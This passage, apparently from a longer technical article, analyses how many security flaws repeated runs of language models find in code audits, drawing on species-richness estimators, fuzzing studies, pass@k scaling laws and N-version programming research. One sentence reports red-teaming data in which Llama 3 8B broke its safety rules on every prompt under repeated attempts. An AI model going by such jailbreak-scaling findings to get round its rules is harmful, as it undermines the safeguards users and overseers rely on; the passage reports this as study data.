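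Both estimates depend on matching duplicates correctly. *Richness estimation with species identity error* (2020) shows that Chao2 becomes inaccurate when observers mistake one species for another that isn't there. The same thing happens in an audit when two runs describe one flaw so differently that the harness lists it twice. If this happened to two of the four doubletons in the example above, the list would have 22 entries, with 12 singletons and two doubletons, and the estimated total would rise from 27 to 54.

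False reports similarly distort the estimates if each run makes up different ones, because they enter the list as singletons. Applying the formulas to raw reports therefore estimates how many more *reports* to expect. Estimating how many more real flaws to expect requires counting only validated finds, and the validator should treat singletons and repeated reports alike.

The Good–Turing estimate is also less reliable when the numbers are small. For searches in which each draw gives exactly one item, the statistician Herbert Robbins proved that the estimate's mean squared error is less than 1/n after n draws. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) reports that he also found a lower bound of 0.6/n for large n. The square root of the upper bound limits the typical error to 0.01 after 10,000 draws, but only to 0.32 after ten. An audit with ten runs can list many more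 than ten items, but three or four singletons are still a weak basis for a forecast.

### Software testing as the discovery of species

Software testers can have far more data than that, because a fuzzer feeds millions of random inputs to a program and watches for crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposes treating fuzzing as an ecological survey. Each input is like a trapped animal, and its species is whatever the tester wants to count, such as the path the input takes through the code or the bug it triggers. Testers can then use the ecologists' estimates to judge how close a search is to finished, even when it has found no bugs.

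His main example is a week-long search of libjpeg-turbo, an image library, with the fuzzer AFL. After 12 hours AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, of which 447 were singletons. By the Good–Turing estimate, one input in about 142,000 would take a new path. After 24 hours there were only 95 singletons, and the estimate had fallen to one in 1.3 million. A crash would count as a new path in this set-up, so this estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new crash.

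The estimates of the total were less steady. After 12 hours there were 70 doubletons, which gives an estimated total of about 6,370 paths, and the counts after 24 hours give about 5,200. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimate was 5,408. The 24-hour estimate was therefore too low, and the 12-hour estimate was probably much too high, even though the formula is supposed to give a lower bound.

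This is partly because AFL keeps any input that reaches new code and alters it to make later inputs, so the detection probabilities change during the search. Böhme tested the method on six programs over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing and found that its errors went in both directions but shrank as the searches continued. Separate agent runs that each start afresh fit the assumption of constant probabilities better than one long fuzzing run does.

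Böhme also stresses that the estimates apply only to what the searcher can reach. He compares a fuzzer that never produces certain inputs to a net that lets small animals through its mesh. A flaw with p = 0 never becomes a singleton, so it never affects the estimates.

### Twice the machines for one more bug

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, asked how many more bugs a tester finds by adding machines. They ran the fuzzer LibFuzzer for six hours on each of 263 programs from Google's OSS-Fuzz project and 25 others that each had at least one known vulnerability. They also ran a second fuzzer, AFL, on six large open-source programs for at least 96 hours. They repeated every experiment between 4 and 20 times, using more than four years of processor time in total.

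The results for larger numbers of machines are simulated. The result for 64 machines, for example, comes from dividing all the times in one machine's record by 64, so a bug that one machine found after 64 minutes counts as found by 64 machines in one minute. This assumes that the machines lose no time to coordination and can use each other's discoveries immediately.

For known bugs, search time fell in proportion to the number of machines. One machine took 5 hours and 55 minutes to produce crashes in 166 of the OSS-Fuzz campaigns, while 512 simulated machines took less than a minute. This speedup is more an assumption than a discovery, since it follows directly from the method (355 minutes divided by 512 is about 42 seconds).

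Within a fixed time, each doubling of the machines added roughly the same number of new bugs, or of newly reached pieces of code. In most of the LibFuzzer experiments, a straight line against the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97% of the variation. Böhme and Falk call this an exponential cost, because finding one more bug in a day might take twice as many machines, and the next one twice as many again. They imagine a company that finds five new bugs by increasing its machines from 25,000 to 2.5 million. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find another five in the same time.

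For AFL, the number of inputs worth keeping followed the same pattern in three of the six programs and grew even more slowly in the other three. In the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines did no better than eight on one measure of code reached. The XML library libxml2 was an exception in the other direction, with a sudden late surge. When Böhme and Falk extended that search to 90 days, they found one straight stretch before the surge and another after it.

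Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The OSS-Fuzz results cover only one to eight machines, and many curves look straight over three doublings. The vulnerability counts go up to 256 machines, but they combine 25 programs and count one vulnerability in each. They therefore show that machines find a bug much sooner in some programs than in others, rather than how many bugs they find in a single program. The results for code reached do come from individual programs.

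The assumption of instant sharing also matters for uncoordinated searchers. Böhme and Falk tested it in a small experiment with up to 32 fuzzers. When the fuzzers shared a pool of useful inputs, each built on what the others had found, and the group reached much more code. Without sharing, 32 of them did little better than 32 simple fuzzers that don't learn even from their own discoveries. Searchers who work separately could therefore need more computing to find each new bug.

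### Where the logarithm comes from

The sum of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k shows why doublings matter. A flaw with detection probability p is unlikely to turn up while k is much smaller than 1/p, has about a 63% chance of turning up at k = 1/p if p is small, and is almost certain to turn up once k is several times 1/p. So k runs find roughly the flaws with p above 1/k. Going from 100 runs to 200 mainly adds flaws with p between 1/200 and 1/100, and going to 400 mainly adds those between 1/400 and 1/200.

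If each of these bands contains the same number of flaws, each doubling adds the same number of finds, so the total grows with the logarithm of k. Statisticians call such probabilities log-uniform. Böhme and Falk simulated this case with up to 1,000 items. They gave each item a detection probability of 2^(−X) in the original time budget, with X drawn evenly between 0 and 32, so 1,000 items put about 31 in each band. They got a nearly straight line.

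Other mixtures of flaws give other curves:

| Detection probabilities | What happens as k doubles |
|---|---|
| All equal and small | Finds nearly double at first, then stop once k is several times 1/p |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | Finds level off quickly, with 91% of the flaws after ten runs |
| Equal numbers in each halving of p | Each doubling adds about the same number of finds |
| More flaws in each rarer band | Each doubling adds more than the one before |

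The 91% figure comes from averaging the formula over all values of p, which gives k/(k + 1). Böhme and Falk considered this case unrealistic because ten times as many machines would then find most of the remaining bugs. They concluded that the probabilities for real bugs and pieces of code are closer to log-uniform, but they inferred this from the shape of their curves and didn't measure them separately.

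A curve can look logarithmic even when the mixture of p values is far from log-uniform. The ten-flaw target has only three values of p, yet its expected total rises from 5.3 after five runs to 6.2, 7.2, 7.9 and 8.7 with successive doublings. Each doubling adds between 0.7 and 1.0, which an auditor with noisy data might well mistake for a constant gain. But after 80 runs an average of only 1.3 flaws remain to be found, and a projection that kept adding 0.9 per doubling would exceed the true total of ten before 320 runs.

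On a logarithmic curve, the gain from one more run after k runs is roughly proportional to 1/k. If each doubling adds one flaw, the run after the tenth adds about 0.14 flaws and the run after the hundredth about 0.014. To keep finding flaws at the same rate, the auditor would have to keep doubling the number of searchers.

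## Do repeated runs of one language model follow this curve?

The formula for distinct flaws should fit fresh runs of one model on the same code, because neither the model nor the code changes between runs. Wu and colleagues tested such runs by scanning one version of a library ten times.

### Ten scans of Pillow

Pillow is a Python library for reading and editing images. Wu and colleagues scanned an old version with gpt-5-mini, a small, cheap model, using the harness from their audit of 14 programs. The harness listed 30,594 places that matched its rules, discarded about 70% of them with a fixed filter, and merged duplicates, which left 8,115 candidates. None of these steps uses a language model, so gpt-5-mini got the same candidates in the same 1,345 batches every time. In terms of the box model, every searcher opened every box, and the runs could differ only in what the model recognized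 as a flaw.

Each of the ten runs reported between 125 and 147 locations, 134 on average, but the lists differed. Together the runs reported 243 distinct locations, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one.

| Runs | Average length of the combined list | Share of the ten-run list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 55.3% |
| 2 | 166 | 68% |
| 3 | 184 | 75.8% |
| 5 | 208 | 85.7% |
| 10 | 243 | 100% |

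These are averages over all possible choices of runs, so the order of the runs doesn't matter. The second run added 32 locations, the third added 18, the fourth and fifth added about 12 each, and the last five added about 7 each. But the gain per doubling stayed about the same: going from one run to two added 32 locations, and going from five to ten added 35. This is consistent with the roughly logarithmic growth Böhme and Falk saw in fuzzing, although ten runs cover only a little more than three doublings.

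A single average detection probability fits these data badly. If each of the 243 locations had a 55% chance of appearing in any given run, we would expect fewer than one to appear in all ten runs and about one to appear in exactly one run. In fact, 56 appeared in all ten and 55 appeared in exactly one. Nielsen and Landauer's quick estimate, based on the first two rows of the table, gives a total of 176 locations, but three runs already find more than that.

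Almost all the variation came from the model giving different verdicts on the same location in different runs. Compared with the combined list, the ten runs had 1,087 omissions in total. In 1,061 of these, the model had labeled the location a false alarm, and in the other 26 it had abstained. The model gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 93% of the candidates.

### What would an eleventh run add?

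The ten runs produced 55 singletons, which are locations that only one run reported. By the Good–Turing estimate, an eleventh run should add 55/10, or about 5.5, new locations on average, but the ten runs varied widely, contributing from 1 to 10 singletons each.

Some of that spread may come from the batches, because verdicts in these scans tended to change together within a batch (a correlation of 0.71) but not between batches. The 509 candidates that the model classified as flawed in some runs and harmless in others were all in 153 of the 1,345 batches. A run that flags code in one source file more readily than usual can therefore add several locations at once.

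The Chao2 estimate puts the total that this set-up could report at about 302 locations, so ten runs had found about 80% of them. The projection formula for several runs gives about 35 new locations from ten more runs, as does extending the logarithmic pattern by one doubling. The two forecasts diverge with more runs, and after 40 runs the logarithmic pattern gives 313 locations, more than the Chao2 total. This doesn't contradict the Chao2 estimate, which is a lower bound, but ten runs are too few to tell which forecast is better.

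### Twenty-one flaws that came to light later

None of the 243 locations counts as a validated find, because Wu and colleagues stopped these scans before the stage that tries to trigger each flaw in the running program. They could still check the scans against 21 vulnerabilities in the scanned version that were disclosed and fixed after that version's date.

Only five of the 21 flaws were among the candidates that reached the model. The ten runs together caught four of those five, while a typical run caught one. If each of the five had a detection probability of 0.2, ten independent runs would catch 4.5 of them on average, so the result is about what the formula predicts. Five flaws are too few for a stricter test.

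The other 16 never reached the model. The harness had not listed 14 of them, in eight cases because it had no rule for that type of weakness, and its filter had removed the other two. Ten runs raised recall on the known vulnerabilities from about 5% to 19%, but no number of runs could have raised it above 24%, because rerunning the model could not recover those 16. The estimate of 302 does not reflect this limit because it covers only the findings the model might produce from the candidates it receives, including false alarms.

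The four known vulnerabilities that it did catch on Pillow are also a reason not to discard reports that don't recur. A rule that kept only what most runs reported would probably have removed most of them. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, reports that matched the reference list were more stable and usually turned up in all five scans. But stable reports can also be wrong. One of the Snyk test programs has a mock database function that only logs its input, and all 25 model runs reported a database vulnerability there.

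### Does a second run help as much elsewhere?

Wu and colleagues tested a single target, Pillow, with one main configuration. They also ran OpenAI's Codex security harness ten times on the same version of Pillow, and those runs overlapped much less than the main configuration's. How much a rerun adds therefore depends on the harness as well as the model.

Other audits have fewer repeats but better-checked results. For *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) scanned a production codebase twice with each of 24 combinations of model and agent software, and counted only security flaws that survived a separate review. Of all the flaws that either run found, between 35% and 83% were found by both. If the two runs find the same number of flaws, the second therefore adds between 9% and 48% to the first one's list. The figure for Pillow was 24%, in the middle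 of this range. So reruns can add confirmed flaws as well as extra reports, though two runs can't show how quickly the gains shrink afterwards.

A model that gives the same result on every run may be missing the same vulnerability each time. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) gave six models four WordPress plugins, each with one known vulnerability, and ran every combination of model, plugin and prompt three times. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, giving the same result all three times in 95% of cases, but it also had the most cases in which all three runs missed the vulnerability. The two Qwen models were consistent in only 50% of cases. All six models missed one plugin's vulnerability in all three runs of all five prompts, 90 misses in total.

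### Ten cheap runs or one expensive run?

Wu and colleagues also ran six other models once each on the 8,115 Pillow candidates. The five paid models appear here alongside gpt-5-mini.

| Model | Runs | Locations reported | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 1 | 134 | $161 |
| gpt-5-mini | 5 | 208 | about $800 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 127 | $900 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 121 | $869 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 125 | $71 |
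| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 36 | $575 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 8 | $330 |

One run of gpt-5-mini covered 78% of what GPT-5.5 reported, almost the same as the 79% overlap between two runs of gpt-5-mini. Ten runs covered 97% to 99% of the lists from GPT-5.5, Sol and Luna. Wu and colleagues conclude that several cheap runs are better value than one expensive run for this task, which requires only verdicts on small pieces of code.

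That holds for the number of reports. Nobody confirmed any of the reported flaws, so whether it holds for real flaws is unknown. The eight reports from Claude Sonnet 4.6 could reflect either stricter judgment or many missed flaws. Luna is also a strong alternative to gpt-5-mini, with nearly as many reports for less than half the price, but it was run only once.

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer evidence because its checker is strict. Its 250 tasks use open-source projects with planted vulnerabilities. The agent is told what the system does and what threats it faces, but has to find the vulnerabilities itself. It passes only if its repair blocks the attacks and the program still works. A single attempt by GPT-6 Astra costs $3.87 on average and succeeds 64.2% of the time, while one by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs $0.04 and succeeds 57.6% of the time.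 With four attempts per task, costing $0.16 in total, Flash succeeds at least once on 73.6% of the tasks. That is better than one attempt by Astra, provided that something can pick out the successful repair.

Retries help some models much more than others:

| Agent's model | Success, one attempt | At least one success in four | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 66 |
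| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | 92 |

GPT-6 Astra passed 138 tasks every time and failed 68 every time, so a retry could make a difference on only 44. If all tasks were equally hard, four independent attempts would produce at least one success on 98% of them.

### Thousands of attempts at problems with known answers

Audits show only the start of the curve because each run is expensive. For problems whose answers a program can check, researchers can run thousands of attempts. Each problem corresponds to a flaw in an audit and has its own chance p of being solved in one attempt. The expected share of problems solved after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k across the problems.

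Much of this work starts from *Large Language Monkeys*, by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024). They gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in four sets of mathematics and programming problems, and up to 250 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. They define "coverage" as the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of programming contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

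Brown and colleagues found that most of their curves roughly follow

share solved ≈ e^(a × k^b),

where a and b are negative numbers that depend on the model and the problems. The exponent shrinks towards zero as k grows, so the share rises towards 100%, with each doubling of k shrinking the exponent by the same factor. Some curves fit poorly. One family of older models, Pythia, solved none of the contest problems in 10,000 attempts, and no formula of this form can describe a curve that stays at zero.

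### How a power law comes out of exponentials

This result looks odd at first. For any one problem, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. Yet when most of the problems are already solved, the formula from Brown and colleagues implies that the share still unsolved falls only as a power of k, which is much slower. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference by the spread of p across problems:

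1. After k attempts, the problems that remain unsolved are mostly those with p below about 1/k.
2. Suppose that near zero the density of problems with success probability p is about C × p^(b−1), for some positive constants C and b. (This b is positive, unlike the one in the formula above.) Then the share of problems with p below x is proportional to x^b.
3. With x = 1/k, the share still unsolved should be roughly proportional to k^(−b).

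For a precise version, replace (1 − p)^k by e^(−kp), which is nearly the same when p is small, and average over the problems:

share unsolved ≈ ∫ C × p^(b−1) × e^(−kp) dp = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b).

Here Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1, and each doubling of the attempts roughly halves the number of unsolved problems. If b = 0.25, there are many more very hard problems, and each doubling solves only about 16% of the remaining problems. The log-uniform mixture that Böhme and Falk proposed corresponds to b = 0. It can't extend down to p = 0, because equal numbers of items in infinitely many bands would require infinitely many items.

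Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: if the unsolved share follows a power law, the density of p near zero must have this form. In data from Brown and colleagues, they confirmed that failures on each mathematics problem fall exponentially while the average follows a power law. In data on attempts to make models break their safety rules, they found an exception, Llama 3 8B, which broke its rules on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts. It had no tail of very hard prompts, and its curve rose faster than a power law.

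The argument requires attempts at the same problem to be independent. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured the dependence between such attempts and found it close to zero, as one would expect when each attempt starts afresh. They also show that if the model has no chance of solving some problems, the curve levels off at 100% minus the share of those problems.

### Why a short series can't settle the long run

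Predicting the result of 1,000 attempts from 16 would save a lot of money. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that a short series is not enough, in general, to predict the result of a longer one, even with an unlimited number of problems.

If a model attempts each problem once and half the attempts succeed, every problem might have p = 0.5, or the model might always solve half the problems and never solve the rest. A second attempt at each problem would distinguish these cases, because the solved share would rise to 75% in the first and stay at 50% in the second. But for any number of attempts, other pairs of cases would give the same solved shares up to that number and differ at the next. Revealing the rarer successes therefore requires more attempts per problem, since adding problems only makes the success counts more precise.

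Singh and Singh used the 10,000-attempt records from Brown and colleagues to work out which failure rates at 1,000 attempts would be consistent with what could be learned from 16 attempts. For four combinations of model and problem set, the highest possible rate was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. For one set of school mathematics problems, 64 attempts were enough to determine the rate almost exactly, because a single very hard problem accounted for all the remaining failures.

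Forecasters narrow the range by assuming a shape for the distribution of p. A common choice, the beta distribution, understated the remaining failures on those school problems by a factor of at least 85 in one version of the test. A forecast from the ten Pillow runs is reasonable for the eleventh run, but for the thousandth it would depend mostly on the assumed shape.

### Newer models and flatter curves

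Reinforcement learning, a now common training method that rewards a model for correct answers, can also change the curve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), it raised a model's success rate with one attempt from 19.7% to 31.6% on a set of 377 questions. But with 1,024 attempts per question, the trained model solved only 12 questions that the original had never solved, so most of the improvement came from questions the original could already solve some of the time. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes a stronger effect, in which training improves the first attempt but lowers the share of problems that many attempts solve. Reruns therefore add less after such training. This might be why GPT-6 Astra gains so little from retries on CWE-bench, but Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did not test for causes.

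The gains can also shrink faster than they would on a logarithmic curve. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 very hard mathematics problems. One run solved 29% of them, and all 32 together solved 46%. The first doubling added 5.4 percentage points, and the later ones added 4.5, 3.3, 2.1 and 1.5. Epoch AI guessed that with further runs the total would level off below 50%. It then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, and GPT-5 solved none of them. A problem that GPT-5 had a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving on each run would usually remain unsolved after 100 more runs, so some of the ten may still have been within its reach.

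Reruns of a newer model can still solve problems that no earlier run had solved. On Tier 4, a separate and harder part of the benchmark, ten runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 38% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. One of those runs solved a problem that no model had solved before. By then, models had solved 20 of the 48 Tier 4 problems (42%) at least once.

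## What happens to the theory when searchers share blind spots?

Bay and Yearick found almost no dependence between repeated attempts at the same problem. Yet GPT-6 Astra got the same result on all four attempts at most CWE-bench tasks, which doesn't look like independence. Both can be true because whether runs are independent depends on what the observer already knows.

Suppose a codebase has two flaws, and each run has a 60% chance of finding flaw A and no chance of finding flaw B. Whether one run finds A doesn't change the chance that the next run will. Now suppose someone picks one of the two flaws by tossing a coin and doesn't say which. The first run has a 30% chance of finding the chosen flaw. If it misses, the chosen flaw is more likely to be B, so the chance that the next run finds it falls to 17%, even though the runs haven't influenced each other.

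Statisticians call such runs conditionally independent, meaning that they are independent given a particular flaw. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k therefore holds for each flaw separately, but not when p is an average over flaws. An auditor doesn't know which flaws the code contains, so from the auditor's point of view the runs are dependent.

Research on groups of AI agents discusses correlation both on a fixed question and across many questions. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, write that independent sampling has zero correlation "by construction", which holds for a fixed question. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, describe correlation "even under independent sampling", because they compare the agents' errors across many questions. In one of Bertalanič and Fortuna's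 experiments, with hard multiple-choice questions, the agents agreed almost completely before communicating.

### Unequal chances always mean more misses

The chance that k runs all miss a randomly chosen flaw is the average of (1 − p)^k over the flaws. As the ten-flaw target suggested, it is never lower than the figure that the average p would give. The proof takes two lines, with m for the average of p:

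1. The curve (1 − p)^k is convex, meaning that it bends upward, so it never falls below its tangent at p = m: (1 − p)^k ≥ (1 − m)^k − k(1 − m)^(k−1) × (p − m).
2. Average both sides over the flaws. Since p − m averages zero, the average of (1 − p)^k is at least (1 − m)^k.

With two or more runs, the two sides are equal only if every flaw has the same p. How far apart they are otherwise depends on how p varies. Take three targets that all have an average p of 0.3, so that a single searcher does equally well on each:

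- On the uniform target, every flaw has p = 0.3.
- On the graded target, p follows a Beta(0.3, 0.7) distribution. About a fifth of the flaws have p below 0.01, while a few are almost certain to turn up in any run.
- On the split target, half the flaws have p = 0.6 and the other half have p = 0.

| Searchers | Uniform | Graded | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 46% | 47% |
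| 10 | 97% | 62% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 90% | 50% |

The uniform column is 1 − 0.7^k, and the split column is half of 1 − 0.4^k. For the graded target, the average of (1 − p)^k works out as a product:

share missed by all k = 0.7/1 × 1.7/2 × 2.7/3 × … × (k − 0.3)/k.

Each factor is the chance that one more run misses a flaw that all the earlier runs missed. The factors rise towards 1 because the remaining flaws are harder and harder to find. If ten runs have missed a flaw, an eleventh still has a 30% chance of finding it on the uniform target, but a 2.7% chance on the graded target and less than a 0.01% chance on the split target.

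After three runs, an auditor can barely tell the graded target from the split target, but the two call for different decisions. On the graded target, each doubling of the searchers finds about 19% of the remaining flaws, following the power law that Schaeffer and colleagues derived, with b = 0.3. On the split target, the first ten searchers have found practically everything that copies of this searcher will ever find, so paying for another 990 would add almost nothing.

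Real targets probably mix the two. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) uses a beta distribution for the difficulty of problems and compares the resulting curves with data from several language models, so the graded target imitates reasonably well how p can vary. But a beta distribution gives no flaw a p of exactly zero, whereas in the Pillow scans sixteen known vulnerabilities never reached the model.

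### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers were arguing about this long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. The method was appealing because if two versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, both fail on only one input in a million. A program that gives a wrong output for some input corresponds to a searcher in an audit that misses some flaw.

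Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Each got a different set of tests because a shared set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them.

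Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

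The common faults turned up at both universities, so having the same teachers doesn't explain them. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the specification required comparisons of limited precision, so the answers differed in borderline cases. Other programmers, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

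Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and its designers, Knight and Leveson, answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in their 2001 review of the field, *Modelling software design diversity*, that extra versions still helped in the experiment. Groups of three programs with a majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups did worse than some single programs.

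### Why separate teams still fail together

A year before that paper came out, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained why even teams with no contact at all should be expected to fail together. They imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a specification and pick versions from them at random. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it. Two programs picked separately then both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

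chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If failures were independent, only the first term on the right would remain. That requires zero variance, which occurs only when every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. They illustrated the effect with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the conditions are equally likely and both coins are tossed under the same one, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of the 0.25 expected under independence.

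In a search, θ is the chance of missing a flaw, 1 − p. For two runs, the gap in the convexity argument is exactly the variance of θ, which equals the variance of p. On the split target that variance is 0.09, so two searchers both miss a flaw with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58.

When failures are rare, the variance can be much larger than the other term. Littlewood and colleagues give a made-up example with five possible inputs and four possible programs, in which a randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If two programs failed independently, both would fail 0.0034% of the time, but in the example both fail 0.37% of the time, more than a hundred times as often. Nearly all the failures come from two inputs, which a randomly chosen program gets wrong 60% and 70% of the time, so when one program fails, a second also fails 64% of the time.

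Dependence also raises the number of versions a reliable system needs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, a single program fails on average twice in 10,000 inputs, and the goal is a majority vote that fails less than once in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently. The illustration assumes modest differences in difficulty between inputs, which raise the number needed to seventeen.

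A vote can even become less accurate as more voters are added. If 60% of the possible programs fail on some input, a larger group is more likely to choose the wrong answer for it. Adding searchers doesn't carry this risk as long as the validator is reliable, because one correct report is enough, however many searchers missed the flaw. At worst, a redundant searcher wastes the resources used to run it.

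### Searchers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee drew all their programs from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A or θ_B, and

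chance that both fail = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If they tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In a simple example with the split target, searcher A finds each flaw in one half with probability 0.6 and finds nothing in the other half. Searcher B does the same with the halves swapped. Each searcher alone finds 30% of the flaws on average.

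| Group | Share of flaws found |
|---|---|
| Two copies of A | 42% |
| Two independent searchers, every flaw at p = 0.3 | 51% |
| One A and one B | 60% |
| Ten copies of A | 50% |
| Ten independent searchers, every flaw at p = 0.3 | 97% |
| Five copies of A and five of B | 99% |

Nobody should count on finding such a pair. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between methods from real data and found that it was positive in the 1986 experiment. It was negative in an experiment with planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call contrived. They also say it is an open question whether negative correlation has any practical use, since a project would need many programs from each method to establish it.

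Mixing two kinds of searcher, A and B, can still help when the covariance is positive. Let a and b be the chances that A and B miss a particular flaw. Because (a − b)² is never negative, a × b is at most the average of a² and b². So a mixed pair misses the flaw no more often than a pair of As and a pair of Bs do on average. If the two same-kind pairs are equally good overall, the mixed pair is at least as good as either, and better if a and b differ for some flaws.

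Littlewood and Miller also worked out how to divide a group's places among methods when a single success is enough. With five places and three methods that are equally good in the relevant ways, two As, two Bs and one C are better than three As, one B and one C. But if B is much weaker than A, two As may do better than one of each. Two mediocre methods with very different weaknesses can also beat any pair made from the two best methods, so an auditor who picks a second searcher by its average score alone could pick the wrong one.

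### How many independent searchers is a group worth?

It would be convenient to express all this dependence as a single number. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two searchers, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always succeed and fail together. A common formula for the effective number of searchers in a group of N is

effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Bertalanič and Fortuna trace the formula for the effective number of independent members to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. In a survey, ten people from one village give a pollster less information than ten people from all over the country. If N results each have variance v, and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance (v/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ). The average of n independent results has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number, n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ). As N grows, n approaches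 1/ρ, so with ρ = 0.5 a group of any size is equivalent to at most two independent members.

The formula was made for estimates, where it works well. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found similar ceilings for a decision-maker who combines several estimates with related errors. In Begin and colleagues' experiment, ten copies of one language model bet on the answers to questions in a simulated market. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes the ten equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one agent alone, and markets with up to 40 agents did no better.

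For a search, the formula can point the wrong way. When the searchers are copies, ρ across flaws is the variance of p divided by m(1 − m), which gives these figures for ten searchers:

| | Uniform | Graded | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two searchers | 0 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Effective number by the formula | 10 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Share of flaws found | 97% | 62% | 50% |
| Independent searchers with p = 0.3 that would find as much | 10 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

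The formula gives the group a higher value on the split target than on the graded one, but the group finds fewer flaws there. This happens because ρ describes only pairs of searchers. It determines how often two searchers both miss a flaw, and two searchers do find slightly more on the split target (42% against 40.5%). But the chance that all ten miss a flaw depends mostly on how many flaws have p close to zero, and that number can differ greatly between two distributions with similar correlations.

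The ceiling of 1/ρ is equally unreliable. On the graded target, the formula gives a ceiling of two independent searchers, but a thousand copies find 90% of the flaws, as many as six or seven independent searchers would, and adding more copies still slowly raises the total. The split target does have a ceiling, equivalent to 1.9 independent searchers. Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture a dependence that varies from input to input. To judge how much a group can find, an auditor should measure the share of known flaws that every member misses.

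### Three explanations for the same miss

A record of repeated runs shows which flaws every run missed, but not why. There are at least three possible reasons. The flaw may be hard for anyone to find, perhaps because it appears only when distant parts of the program interact. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, may give every copy the same blind spot. Or the cause may lie outside the model, in a filter that drops the file, a prompt that rules out that type of flaw, or a misleading description of the program.

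Changing one thing at a time helps to separate these. The table gives the likely outcome for a flaw that several runs have missed:

| Cause of the miss | Same model and harness, new run | New model, same harness | Same model, new harness or input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw hard for anyone | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Blind spot of the weights | Missed | Often found | Usually missed |
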